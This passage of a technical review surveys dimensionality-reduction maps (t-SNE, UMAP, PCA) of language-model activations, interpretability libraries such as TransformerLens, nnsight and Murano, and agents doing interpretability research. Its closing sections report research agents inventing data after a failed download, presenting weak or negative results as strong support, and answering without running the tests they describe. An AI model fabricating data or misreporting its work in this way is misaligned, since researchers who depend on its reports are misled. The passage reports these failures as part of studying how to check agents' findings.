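Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the full data. They suggested that distances in thousands of dimensions are unreliable and perhaps not worth preserving. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can draw perfect clusters from barely separated ones, so the maps may instead exaggerate the clusters. The right interpretation depends on the data. Independent noise in many coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores that amount. The map in the worked example would look the same whether the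 100 was noise, in which case t-SNE recovered the real clusters, or part of the signal, in which case it exaggerated them.

t-SNE also has mathematical results in its favour. Bergam and colleagues credit Arora and colleagues, and Linderman and Steinerberger, with proofs that t-SNE separates clusters that are round and far enough apart in the data. These proofs show that real clusters of this kind will appear in the map, but not that clusters in the map are real. The conditions are also strict. Yang and colleagues collected real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show, and none of them met the conditions.

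De Bodt and colleagues defend the maps as a source of hypotheses. In their own research, maps revealed clusters of retracted papers among biomedical abstracts and helped them find duplicated samples and wrong labels, all of which could be checked against the original records. They advise against running clustering or other analyses on the two-dimensional coordinates, because the results would include the map's distortions. They also recommend leaving scales off the axes of t-SNE and UMAP plots, because distances between clusters aren't meaningful there.

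Trying several methods can help, since each has its own bias. In a dataset of developing brain tissue aged 0 to 120 days, t-SNE and UMAP broke a continuous process into clusters, while methods designed for gradual change showed it as a path. Among 3,450 human genomes, t-SNE and UMAP put people with recent common ancestry into separate groups, which overlapped under PCA. But someone with parents from two continents could appear inside one group instead of between the two, which would make human populations look more distinct than they are.

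## Published maps of language-model activations and ways to check them

Researchers also apply PCA, t-SNE and UMAP to language models, and three recent studies mapped different quantities. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) maps the vectors that attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) maps the hidden states of a model doing sums. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) maps measurements of how much each prediction depends on each attention head, rather than the activations themselves.

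| | Ning and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B | Qwen3-4B | Two layers, 3 million parameters |
| One dot in the UMAP map | One block's output at one token | The state behind one digit of an answer | One token in its context |
| Numbers per dot | 512 for LLaMa, reduced from 4,096 | 2,560 | 16 |
| Points | 500,000 | Up to 10,000 | 260,000 |

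### Attention and MLP outputs

Ning and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens and LLaMa on 64 passages of 2,048 tokens, all from books written before 1919. They call the GPT-2 model GPT-2 Large, but they describe 12 blocks, which is the depth of GPT-2 small. In every block of both models, they recorded the outputs of each normalisation, the attention and the MLP, as well as the residual stream after each addition.

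Raw vectors plot poorly because their lengths vary so much. In the middle layers, the first token of a text has a far longer vector than any other, and the other tokens' vectors grow from layer to layer. Long vectors dominate PCA just as high-variance coordinates do, so Ning and colleagues usually left out the first token or scaled every vector to length 1. Scaling stopped the late layers from dominating the plot of all layers, and the layers then formed a visible sequence.

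They also ran PCA without first subtracting the mean, to keep the origin in its place. This changes what PCA looks for. Take the four points (5, 1), (5, −1), (5, 2) and (5, −2):

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, with the mean subtracted | 0 | 2.5 | Second coordinate |
| Mean square, without subtracting it | 25 | 2.5 | First coordinate |

Without centring, the first component accounts for 91% of the total, but all four points have the same value on it. Activations often share a large mean, so one of the plot's two axes may show little besides that mean. Ning and colleagues don't show centred versions of their plots, so the size of this effect is unknown.

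Ning and colleagues' main finding is that attention outputs and MLP outputs occupy separate regions in the middle blocks of both models, under both PCA and UMAP. The PCA plots make the regions look tighter than they are, because each dot is an average over all passages. Averaging 128 independent values shrinks their random spread by a factor of about 11. The UMAP plots don't have this problem. To make them, the researchers fitted the map to 100,000 random vectors and then placed 500,000 others on it, using cosine distance, which ignores vector length.

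After a reviewer questioned the stability of UMAP, the researchers repeated the runs, and the separation appeared every time. In some of the LLaMa maps (three of the six maps shown), a few stray dots lay so far out that everything else shrank into a smaller area. The researchers spent a full day adjusting the settings without fixing this, and fitting the map to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 made it worse.

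They traced some of the stray dots to their tokens. One was a full stop after the title of a recipe for Russian pancakes, the only outlier among 90,068 vectors from that text. Another text had 137 outliers, nearly all from vertical bars. UMAP had put the full stop almost on top of the bars, but its vector was almost at right angles to one of theirs (cosine similarity of about 0.08).

To test the separation of attention and MLP outputs without a map, researchers could train a linear classifier on the original vectors and check whether it can tell the two apart on new passages. Even a perfect score would not show whether later layers use the difference.

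### Digits and carries

Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 addition problems, each with three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so at each digit it has to account for the carry from columns it hasn't reached. Each dot in their map is the hidden state just before the fifth digit, after the final normalisation. They chose problems so that carries of 0, 1 and 2 were equally common at that digit, and cut off every answer at its first error so that earlier mistakes couldn't affect the state.

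The UMAP map has ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write. Each cluster splits into strands according to the carry, and the wrong answers lie mostly in the gaps between clusters. The clusters are also ordered. If the digits in a column add up to 11, a carry of 0, 1 or 2 makes the answer's digit 1, 2 or 3, and these three groups form a path through neighbouring clusters.

The ten clusters are unsurprising. Only multiplication by the unembedding matrix remains, so a state that produces "3" must already match the vector for "3" better than the vector for any other digit. The strands are more informative, because the output is "3" whatever the carry was.

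In the PCA plot, the first two components contained 9.76% and 8.22% of the variance, about 18% together. The plot showed the digit clusters but not the strands, while t-SNE showed both. Wen and colleagues inferred from PCA's failure to show the strands that the structure is non-linear. This is doubtful because the strands could lie along later components, and a linear classifier identified the carry from the full vectors with 96.84% accuracy. They also took the agreement between t-SNE and UMAP as strong evidence that the structure is real, which is doubtful too because both methods work from nearest neighbours and can share an error.

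Their better evidence doesn't depend on a map. They defined a carry potential, Φ, which treats the columns to the right as decimals. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives the carry, 1. They proposed that the model estimates Φ with some random noise before rounding, so that it should make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and σ is the size of the noise,

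```
P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)
```

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The best fit was σ ≈ 0.05. The predicted error rate is then about 16% at δ = 0.05 and practically zero at δ = 0.5. The curve fitted the observed rate of off-by-one errors well, with an R² of 0.80.

They also checked the paths in the original 2,560 dimensions. For each column sum, they measured how far the states were from the centre of the middle group. As Φ rose, the distance fell and then rose again, which is consistent with the map. The exceptions were column sums ending in 8 or 9, where the answer wraps round from 9 to 0.

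Finally, they intervened. They took the direction from the centre of the states that produce 4 with a carry of 1 to the centre of those that produce 5 with a carry of 2, and added multiples of it to individual states:

| State | Φ | Push needed to change the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 4 | 1.62 | 0.5 |
| 4 instead of 5 | 2.00 | 0.3 |
| 5 instead of 4 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| Correct 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |

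The wrong answers changed more easily, which fits the idea that they are near a boundary. But these are only four examples from one path. Also, at the last layer, a push from the "4" states towards the "5" states raises the logit for "5" almost by construction. The same intervention in an earlier layer would be a stricter test of whether the model uses this direction to calculate.

### What a trustworthiness score covers

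Wen and colleagues also reported a trustworthiness score for each map. For every dot, this measure takes the k nearest dots in the map and penalises any that aren't among the k nearest in the original data:

```
T(k) = 1 − 2/(n·k·(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ N_i} max(0, r(i,j) − k)
```

Here n is the number of points, N_i is the set of the k points nearest to i in the map, and r(i,j) is j's rank among i's neighbours in the data, with 1 for the nearest. A map without false neighbours scores 1.

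Suppose nine points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, then 10, 11, 12, then 100, 101, 102, and k is 2. The factor in front of the sums is 2/198, or about 0.01. If one point's two nearest neighbours in the map include a point that is really its seventh nearest, the penalty is 5 and the score falls to 0.95. Suppose instead that the map swaps the second and third groups. Every point's two nearest neighbours are still the other two members of its group. With k = 2, the score depends only on those neighbours, so it is a perfect 1 even though the map now puts the first group closer to the third than to the second.

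At k = 50, UMAP scored 0.9953, t-SNE 0.9907 and PCA 0.8633. These scores are less impressive than they look. With 10,000 points, a random map would score about 0.5, and a map that surrounded every dot with its true 51st to 100th nearest points would score 0.997 with no correct neighbours. UMAP's score therefore shows that neighbours in the map come from roughly the right part of the data. The 30 combinations of digit and carry average about 330 points each if all 10,000 problems are included, so a neighbourhood of 50 usually fits inside one strand. The score supports the claim that the points in a strand belong together, but it is weak evidence of how the strands are arranged, which is why the distances in the original space matter.

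Trustworthiness also does not detect missing neighbours. If a map splits a cluster in two, the dots in each half still have true neighbours, so the score hardly changes. A companion measure, continuity, reverses the calculation and penalises true neighbours that the map has moved apart.

Some newer measures assess how clusters are arranged. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller, 2026) calls this arrangement largely arbitrary in t-SNE and UMAP, and proposes an index to measure how well a map preserves it. The index takes one point from one cluster and two from another, and compares the angle they form at the first point in the original data with the same angle in the map. The score is the average squared difference between the cosines of these angles, so 0 is perfect. The paper tests the index on points from five nested spheres. A UMAP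 map of separate blobs got the best silhouette score, although the spheres lie inside one another. A map that kept more of the nesting scored best on the new index. That is expected, because the map came from a method trained to minimise the index, but the silhouette score still ranked the maps wrongly.

### A map of susceptibilities

Wang and colleagues studied how a small model develops during training. It has 16 attention heads and no MLP blocks. For each token in a text they calculated 16 susceptibilities, one per head. To get a head's susceptibility, they made many small random changes to its weights, with damaging changes less likely than harmless ones, and compared two effects:

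```
χ = −Cov(rise in average loss, loss on this token − average loss)
```

If three equally likely changes raise the average loss by 0, 1 and 2, and the second quantity is 0, 2 and 4, the covariance is 4/3 and χ is about −1.3. In this example, changes that harm the model overall harm this prediction even more, which suggests that the head helps to make it. A positive χ suggests the head works against the prediction.

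They calculated these values for 20,000 tokens from each of 13 datasets, rescaled each of the 16 columns to the same mean and spread, and ran UMAP. The result is a long, thin shape that they call the rainbow serpent, with tokens of different types in coloured stripes. Maps from four stages of training show the shape developing. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 it thickens as tokens that complete a repeated sequence (the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat") move to one side. Earlier work had found that the model's induction circuit, the group of heads that predicts such repetitions, forms at about this time. The maps also show a new structure called the "spacing fin", made up of space and newline tokens that follow other spaces. Tokens with more spaces before them tend to lie further out.

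Wang and colleagues acknowledge UMAP's faults but argue that their findings survive them, because the findings concern large groups and depend only on which points are close together. They support this with several checks:

- They varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that didn't appear in every map. Varying `min_dist` from 0 to 0.5 made little difference.
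- They tested the thickening in the original 16 dimensions. Among tokens that complete a repetition, the second principal component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.
- They averaged the susceptibilities of spacing tokens by the number of spaces before them, which showed how the values change along the fin without using the map.
- They trained three more models from different random starting points. All had a fin. In two of the four models, the fin separated from the body at an intermediate stage, but in the other two it didn't.

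The last check shows that the fin recurs, but its temporary separation may have arisen by chance in particular training runs. The elongated shape is also real, since the first principal component accounts for 95% of the variance.

In that figure, the first two components contain about 98% of the variance, compared with 18% in the addition study, but the PCA plot again doesn't show the finer structure. The fin isn't visible even in a plot of the first three components, and the stripe of numbers appears only in the fifth component. The share of variance in a PCA plot indicates how well it preserves distances overall, not whether a small group of interest will stand out.

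The evidence for the fin is still correlational. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has some mechanism for counting spaces, but they don't explain how it works and didn't disable any heads to test it. They also note that the tokeniser they used produces unusually many separate spaces.

### Repeated runs and stable noise

Ning and colleagues ran UMAP several times and looked for differences between the maps. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), Nylund, Correll and Padilla did this systematically for 31 datasets, running UMAP up to 1,000 times on each at its default settings. They rotated, shifted and scaled each map to fit the first as closely as possible, then measured the remaining differences.

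Some datasets produced a different map on each run. For a dataset made of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed between runs, so two analysts using identical settings could have reported different results. Taking each point's median position across all the runs recovered the clusters in the original data.

The opposite problem, a stable map of data with no clusters, is more worrying. The same team drew points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian and ran UMAP on them repeatedly. The maps were almost identical, with denser and sparser patches that look like structure, because every run started from the same sample and reproduced its accidental clumps. Repetition alone can't distinguish these clumps from a real pattern, which limits what the repeated runs in the attention and MLP study can show.

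Nylund and colleagues address this by adding a little noise to the data before each run or by using only part of it. With 1% or 5% noise, the false patches faded and the usual quality measures hardly changed. With more noise or smaller samples, the maps became worse at showing near neighbours but often better at showing the broad layout. They also tried five ways of displaying the variation between runs. In one, they drew an ellipse around each dot to show how far it moves, which makes unstable points easy to spot.

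A shuffled-data control tests for false structure more directly. The researcher shuffles each column of the data independently, which keeps the values of every coordinate but destroys the relations between them, and then repeats the whole procedure. Any pattern that remains comes from the method or from single coordinates. For the serpent, part of the result can be predicted without running the control. After shuffling, 16 columns with equal variance would give each principal component about 6% of the total, so the actual 95% reflects a strong relation between the heads. Testing the fin this way would require new UMAP runs on shuffled susceptibilities.

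### Errors in the graph and errors in the layout

A false pattern in a UMAP or t-SNE map can come from the graph of neighbours or from the arrangement of the dots, and van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, propose a way to tell which. It requires a label for each point, such as the carry in the addition study. For point i,

```
precision = weight of i's links to points with its label / weight of all its links
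recall    = TP / (TP + FN)
```

TP is the number of point i's neighbours that share its label. In the strict version of recall, FN counts all the other points with that label. In the lenient version, FN counts only those not connected to i by a chain of links between points with that label.

Suppose a point links to two points with its own label (weights 0.7 and 0.5) and one point with a different label (weight 0.3). Its precision is (0.7 + 0.5)/(0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.8. If four other points share its label, its strict recall is 2/4 = 0.5, because it links directly to only two of them. If it can reach all four through a chain of links, its lenient recall is 1.

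Van der Hoorn and colleagues used this on 19,029 nerve fibres from eight bundles in a brain. In one UMAP map, one bundle cut another in two. Lenient recall for the divided bundle was very high, so its fibres were connected in the graph and the layout must have caused the split. A second run with the same settings kept the bundle together. The second map also had a better silhouette score, but that score couldn't have shown that the split was an artefact.

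A second dataset had the opposite problem. It contained measurements of six human activities, but UMAP didn't show six clusters. Precision was 97% for one activity, but the other five formed two mixed groups in the graph itself, so no layout could have separated them. When van der Hoorn and colleagues replaced the six labels with three clusters found in the original data, precision rose considerably. The original labels didn't correspond to clusters. Some groups of tokens in a language model may not correspond to clusters either, and a researcher who adjusts the settings until the expected groups appear would never find out.

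An older method, NeRV, also uses precision and recall, but it applies them to the finished layout and needs no labels. Precision is the share of a dot's neighbours in the map that are also neighbours in the data, and recall is the share of its neighbours in the data that are still close in the map. If a dot has 10 neighbours in the map, 8 of them genuine, and 20 in the data, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4. Torn clusters lower recall. False neighbours lower precision, so LLaMa's full stop, which appeared among the vertical bars, would have had low precision.

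### Viewers

Interactive viewers make it easier to inspect the data behind each dot. TensorFlow's Embedding Projector, which Google released in 2016, runs PCA, t-SNE and UMAP in the browser and works best with thousands of points rather than millions. When the user clicks a dot, it lists the nearest neighbours in the original space, so the user can quickly spot dots that are close only on the map. For PCA, it also gives the share of the total variance that the plot captures.

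Emblaze, a notebook tool from 2022, compares several maps of the same points. It animates the change between maps and helps users find points whose neighbours differ from map to map, so it suits comparisons between layers or repeated runs. Apple's Embedding Atlas, from 2025, can display a few million points. It links the map to a table and charts, so a selection in one filters the others. It also labels clusters automatically, which can make a cluster look established even if it doesn't exist in the data.

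None of the three normally colours the dots by how much the map distorts their surroundings. De Bodt and colleagues call for software that does this, because quality can vary across a map and a single score doesn't show that variation.

### How people read the maps

Outside computer science, researchers mostly use these maps to compare clusters. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, first analysed citations in 21,249 papers from fields other than computer science, mathematics and engineering. t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were the most cited methods. They then read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business closely and recorded how each one interpreted its plots:

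| What the paper interpreted | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Several clusters | 65% |
| The overall layout or the axes | 48% |
| The relation to another variable, such as colour | 41% |
| A single cluster | 32% |
| A single point | 13% |
| Several points | 11% |
| Outliers | 7% |

The two most common interpretations often rely on distances between clusters or on the meaning of directions. PCA, which many of the papers used, gives some support for both, but t-SNE and UMAP give very little. Cashman and colleagues found that misinterpretations were common, though 71 papers are a small sample and the study doesn't cover maps of language models.

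They also describe a habit of first checking that a map shows something already known, then treating its other patterns as discoveries. The serpent study does this when it shows the known induction circuit and then presents the spacing fin as new. Recovering a known result makes the method more credible, but a new pattern still needs its own evidence.

Specialists in data analysis make the same mistakes. Gunaratne and colleagues, citing work by Jeon and colleagues, report that analysts routinely draw wrong conclusions from the positions, shapes and nesting of clusters. De Bodt and colleagues also cite Jeon's work on frequent misuse, along with user studies that suggest why it persists. People tend to ignore what a method was designed to preserve, and they prefer eye-catching maps, especially those with clearly separated groups. A researcher who tries many settings and publishes the most attractive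 map is therefore likely to choose one that exaggerates the clusters. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting the range of settings tried and including some of the other maps in the supplement.

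## How the tools compare and fit together

Access tools extract activations from a model, viewers display them, and reduction methods summarise thousands of them in one picture. The table compares all nine cases. "Largest model shown" means the largest model on which someone has demonstrated the tool, though it may work on larger ones.

| Case | Reads | Can intervene | Largest model shown | Match to the original model | Skill needed | Most likely false conclusion |
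|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Nearly every activation | Yes | Mixtral (47 billion parameters) | Exact with raw weights, apart from adapter errors | Python | A head with a large logit attribution is necessary |
| nnsight | Any module's values | Yes | Llama 3.1 405B | Runs the original code | Python and the model's own names | A layer hardly matters (when the code changed only one prompt) |
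| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | By steering | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Runs vLLM's version of the model | Python, plus a GPU cluster for large models | The model normally uses any direction that can steer it |
| BertViz | Attention weights | No | GPT-2 and BERT | Exact weights | A notebook | The token with the most attention decided the answer |
| InTraVisTo | Hidden states | Yes, by swapping tokens | Mistral 7B | Exact states, approximate words | A browser | Information that doesn't show up as a word is absent |
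| Neuronpedia | Features | By steering, for some models | Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Flash | Approximate, without the reconstruction error | A browser | The label covers everything that activates the feature |
| circuit-tracer | Features and their links on one prompt | Yes | Qwen3 14B | Same answer, approximate route | A browser, or Python for more control | The graph is the whole mechanism |
| PCA, t-SNE and UMAP | Any set of vectors | No | The model's size sets no limit | Distorted distances | Python and some statistics | Wide gaps mean well-separated groups |
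| Published maps | Block outputs, hidden states or susceptibilities | Not in the map itself | LLaMa-7B | Distorted distances | None, but easy to misread | A new cluster is a mechanism in the model |

Access tools have been used on much larger models than circuit graphs have. Anyone with enough GPUs can read the residual stream of a trillion-parameter model, but building a circuit graph also requires large transcoders.

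### What each design gives up

Larson calls TransformerLens's original single implementation "a beautiful design in theory", but its uniform interface made it less exact. nnsight is exact but lacks a uniform interface. TransformerBridge and nnterp are compromises between the two, which shifts the risk from arithmetic errors to mistranslated names. If a familiar hook name refers to a different point in OLMo 2, the model's final outputs are still correct, so comparing them with Hugging Face's won't reveal the mistake.

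vLLM-Lens sacrifices flexibility for speed by giving access only to the residual stream. In return, according to *vLLM Lens*, different requests in the same batch can use probes, steering and activation oracles. The plug-in also works when the GPUs each hold some of a model's experts, or when several copies of the model share the requests. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* presents a competing system and claims that no earlier one could record activations in a single pass, decode them into words afterwards and steer several layers, all at full multi-GPU speed. vLLM-Lens, which is a month older, already did all of this except the decoding. A sensible approach is to develop an experiment on a small model with a flexible tool, then move it to an inference engine once the steps are settled.

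Displays become readable by omitting information. A circuit graph pruned to fit on a screen accounts for less of its nodes' input than a larger graph does. Feature labels omit even more. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* describes a manual check of the first 50 features in a Gemma 2 autoencoder, in which 38% of the automatic explanations failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, some described the input when the feature was about the output, and others were wrong or unreadable.

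Two readable accounts of the same behaviour can also disagree. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small picks a number greater than the one given earlier in the prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* returned to the task with cross-layer transcoders and found readable features, including some for whether a number is odd or even, but the mechanism it described differed in places from the earlier account. Both accounts may be right, because a transcoder graph and a patching study simplify the model in different ways.

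### The work of joining them

Most studies need several of these tools, which use different names for the same activation. The residual stream after layer 5 of GPT-2 is `blocks.5.hook_out` in TransformerBridge, `model.transformer.h[5].output` in nnsight and `model.layers_output[5]` in nnterp. Token positions can differ too. TransformerLens adds an extra first token, so position 3 in nnsight is position 4 in TransformerLens. A researcher who takes an activation from one library and a feature from another has to write code to match the names and positions, and a mistake in that code may not cause an error.

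Murano, an open-source framework from August 2026, tries to take over this work. Its users list steps in order, and the steps cover loading, recording, attribution, intervention and evaluation. Each step declares which results it needs and which it produces. In simplified form, this finds what a sparse autoencoder makes of some prompts and then steers with one of its features:

```python
gemma = MuranoModel(model_name)
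sae = SAEEncode(gemma, release=sae_release, sae_id=sae_name)
found = Pipeline([LoadPrompts(examples), sae]).run()

push = sae_steer(gemma, sae.sae_model, chosen_feature, alpha=strength)
steered = Pipeline([LoadPrompts(new_prompts), push]).run()
```

Murano also has one format for addresses, in which `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` is the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. Path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another, accepts an address for a single query, key or value, but all other operations reject it.

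Combining tools causes further problems. Murano runs on nnterp, which runs on nnsight, which runs Hugging Face's code, so a change in Hugging Face's code can affect all three tools. Murano checks a step's inputs only just before that step runs, so a long recording can finish before the user learns that a later step is missing an input, unless they call `validate()` first. When Murano saves results, it skips data types it has no rule for, usually with a warning.

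Makou and colleagues measured the benefit by counting statements in the core of three experiments:

| Experiment | With Murano | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every attention head | 17 | 35 (nnsight) |
| One intervention with a truth direction | 10 | 14 (nnsight) |
| Finding a feature and steering with it | 13 | 24 (SAELens) |

The Murano paper says that these counts don't measure usability. Fewer statements could mean fewer mistakes, or mistakes in places users can't see. The paper doesn't measure how long users take, how many errors they make, how fast Murano runs or how much memory it uses. It also doesn't test whether the common address format helps, or how hard it is to add a new method.

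### Mary and John again

As a first test, Makou and colleagues repeated part of the 2022 study of GPT-2 small. That study had identified three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the end of the prompt, and two "negative mover" heads, which work against it. Makou and colleagues replaced each head's output at the final token with its output from a corrupted prompt, and measured the change in the logit difference between the two names. Replacing the three name movers (L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, where L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9) caused the three largest drops, and replacing the two negative movers caused the two largest rises. This ranking matches the published account.

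They then replaced the outputs of all three name mover heads with average values. The logit difference rose about 1%, from 3.484 to 3.520, though it should have fallen if the model depended on these heads.

The two results are compatible because the experiments ask different questions. To rank the heads, Makou and colleagues kept the outputs of all the other heads fixed at their clean values, so no other head could react to the change. The ablation, as they describe it, has no such restriction. Take a main head that adds 2 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and a backup head that adds 2 only when the main head fails:

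| | Main head | Backup head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Main head patched, backup fixed | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Main head averaged out, backup free | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The main head ranks first by a wide margin, but the model still works without it. The most likely explanation is that backup heads take over, since the original study found such heads in GPT-2 small. Makou and colleagues don't report which heads compensated for the ablation. Repeating it with the other heads' outputs held fixed would test this explanation directly.

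Someone could easily have written that these three heads "are responsible for" the answer if they had run only the ranking, or might have concluded that the heads do nothing if they had run only the ablation.

Another part of the reproduction gave mixed results. In the published account, "S-inhibition" heads stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name by changing the name movers' queries. Patching that route reduced the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs for L9H9 and by 22.8% for L10H0, but increased it by 4.9% for L9H6. Patching the values instead had no measurable effect, as in the original.

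### A direction for truth

The other reproduction concerns work by Marks and Tegmark from 2024 on LLaMA-2-13B. They averaged the model's activations on true statements, averaged those on false ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting direction to the activations for a false statement should push the model towards answering TRUE, and subtracting it from those for a true statement should push it towards FALSE. The score is the share of the original gap between true and false statements that the push covers:

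| | Marks and Tegmark | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Subtracting it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These results agree closely, but the match was looser for probes trained to tell true statements from false ones, where the largest of 24 differences in accuracy was 10.53 percentage points. Makou and colleagues used one fixed set of prompts and settings, so it is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the software.

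In their third case, a demonstration rather than a reproduction, they steered a small Gemma model with a feature that promotes the word "California". At a strength of 420, two of the four outputs contained broken or repeated fragments of words, and at 2,000 all four became repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". Steering results therefore need to be reported with the strength used.

### Three tables by three competitors

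*TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) and *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) are, like Murano, attempts to put everything in one package. *TDHook* works with any PyTorch model, including image models and game-playing agents, and has more than 25 ready-made methods. *INTERPRETO* covers language models from early BERT variants onwards. It uses nnsight to collect activations, learns concepts from them, labels the concepts and estimates how much each one matters to the output.

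All three papers have a table of rival libraries, and in all three the authors' own library comes out best. Poupart says openly that the features in the table were "selected to highlight" TDHook's strengths. One column is for support of TensorDict, the data format on which TDHook is built. The papers' ratings of the same libraries are hard to reconcile:

| Library | Makou and colleagues | Poupart | Poché and colleagues |
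|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Four of seven operations built in, three with extra code | No ready-made methods, no general way to intervene | Access to activations only |
| nnsight | Two built in, five with extra code | General way to intervene, no ready-made methods | Access to activations only |
| pyvene | Four built in, two with extra code, one missing | General way to intervene, no ready-made methods | Not listed |

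One table lists attribution and patching for TransformerLens, while another lists no methods. Poupart's count seems to exclude anything users build from hooks. The rating for intervention is harder to justify, since `run_with_hooks` exists for that purpose.

The tables are still useful where they agree. None lists feature learning as a function of TransformerLens or nnsight; that is the job of SAELens and similar libraries. According to Poché and colleagues, SAELens doesn't label the features it learns. Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI, labels features and scores the labels but doesn't learn features, and SAE-Vis only displays them. Neuronpedia does most of these jobs but doesn't learn features. A project that starts with a model and ends with labelled, tested features therefore still needs three or four packages, or one package that wraps them.

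Poupart's benchmarks also need careful interpretation because they predate TransformerBridge. TDHook takes up about half as much disk space as TransformerLens, which used extra memory at start-up under its old design to convert models to its own format.

### Tools built by coding agents

Coding agents, language models that write and run code on their own, have made it easier to write a missing component than to look for a library that has it. Lin and colleagues put the cost of a new interpretability tool at "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". Finding and sorting these new tools has become a problem, and Neuronpedia now hosts a public catalogue of them.

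Some tools now have documentation written for AI agents. NNsight offers packaged instructions that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can install. mlxterp's *Agentic Interpretability Guide* describes a library that an agent can use to run a whole investigation overnight, from hypothesis to report. These instructions can also go out of date. NNsight's guide for agents still has the outdated `output[0]` line, and an agent may repeat it in every script it writes.

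Writing model adapters is the most convincing use of AI assistance so far, because the result can be checked against a right answer. Larson has been building a tool in which Claude drafts a TransformerBridge adapter from a model's Hugging Face name, and hopes eventually to automate the whole job. The library's verification tests apply to the adapter whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Zach Goldfine's MechInterp-Replication lets an agent repeat a published study on another model, even on a laptop, and submit the result for review. Its first draft replication repeats Anthropic's research on emotion concepts on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. There is no reference for checking these replications, and Lin and colleagues would like to see the tool compared with replications done by hand. Until someone does that, a successful replication from the tool is only a reason to examine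 the finding more closely.

### Whether the agents' findings are right

Agents also use the tools to do research. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes rival explanations of a feature, writes prompts to tell them apart and searches for new features. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) reports from experience that agents tend to present results too favourably. For example, agents invented data when a download failed, called an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal" and accepted a suspicious 100% accuracy as a discovery. Goodfire has a second model review the work, but human checking remains the bottleneck.

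*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the role of each part was known in advance. With a workflow that forces the agent to observe, form a hypothesis and test it, the best models chose the right category for 79% of components and described the overall task correctly in 83% of cases. Their descriptions of individual components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

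Plain Claude Code, which had no set workflow, described the task correctly 76.7% of the time, as often as the same model did with the workflow. But it ran a causal test in only 15 of 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model under study. A correct answer from an agent therefore doesn't show that it ran a causal test.

Khan and colleagues also tested how well models could explain a circuit for addition in Llama 3 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten components correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro explained only one. Gemini often mistook a logit-lens signal for a cause, a mistake people also make.

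The Mary and John task is a particularly poor test for agents because the underlying model may already know the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that seemed competitive with human experts on six published circuits. When they asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any tools, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. A famous result is still a fair test for Murano, since a library has no memory of published papers. They then mixed noise into the experimental results to see whether the agent was using them. Its accuracy hardly changed until noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then it dropped. The agent therefore did use the results, but it may also have relied on what Claude remembered about the circuits.

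Agreement with the published answer is a doubtful standard. One head in Pythia 160M is labelled a "previous-token head" in published work, but Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time on 150 ordinary texts. They suggest a check that needs no published answer, which is to swap the weights of two heads that supposedly do the same job and see whether the model's output stays the same. Groups drawn up by human experts did better on this check than random groups, and the agent's groups usually scored in between.

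In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 20 finished research projects by agents and ten by people. They built an agent that reruns the code instead of just reading the report. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, often a missing package or an array of the wrong shape. In one agent's replication of the Mary and John study, the circuit on its own kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so it slightly favoured the wrong name, but the agent wrote in its report that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

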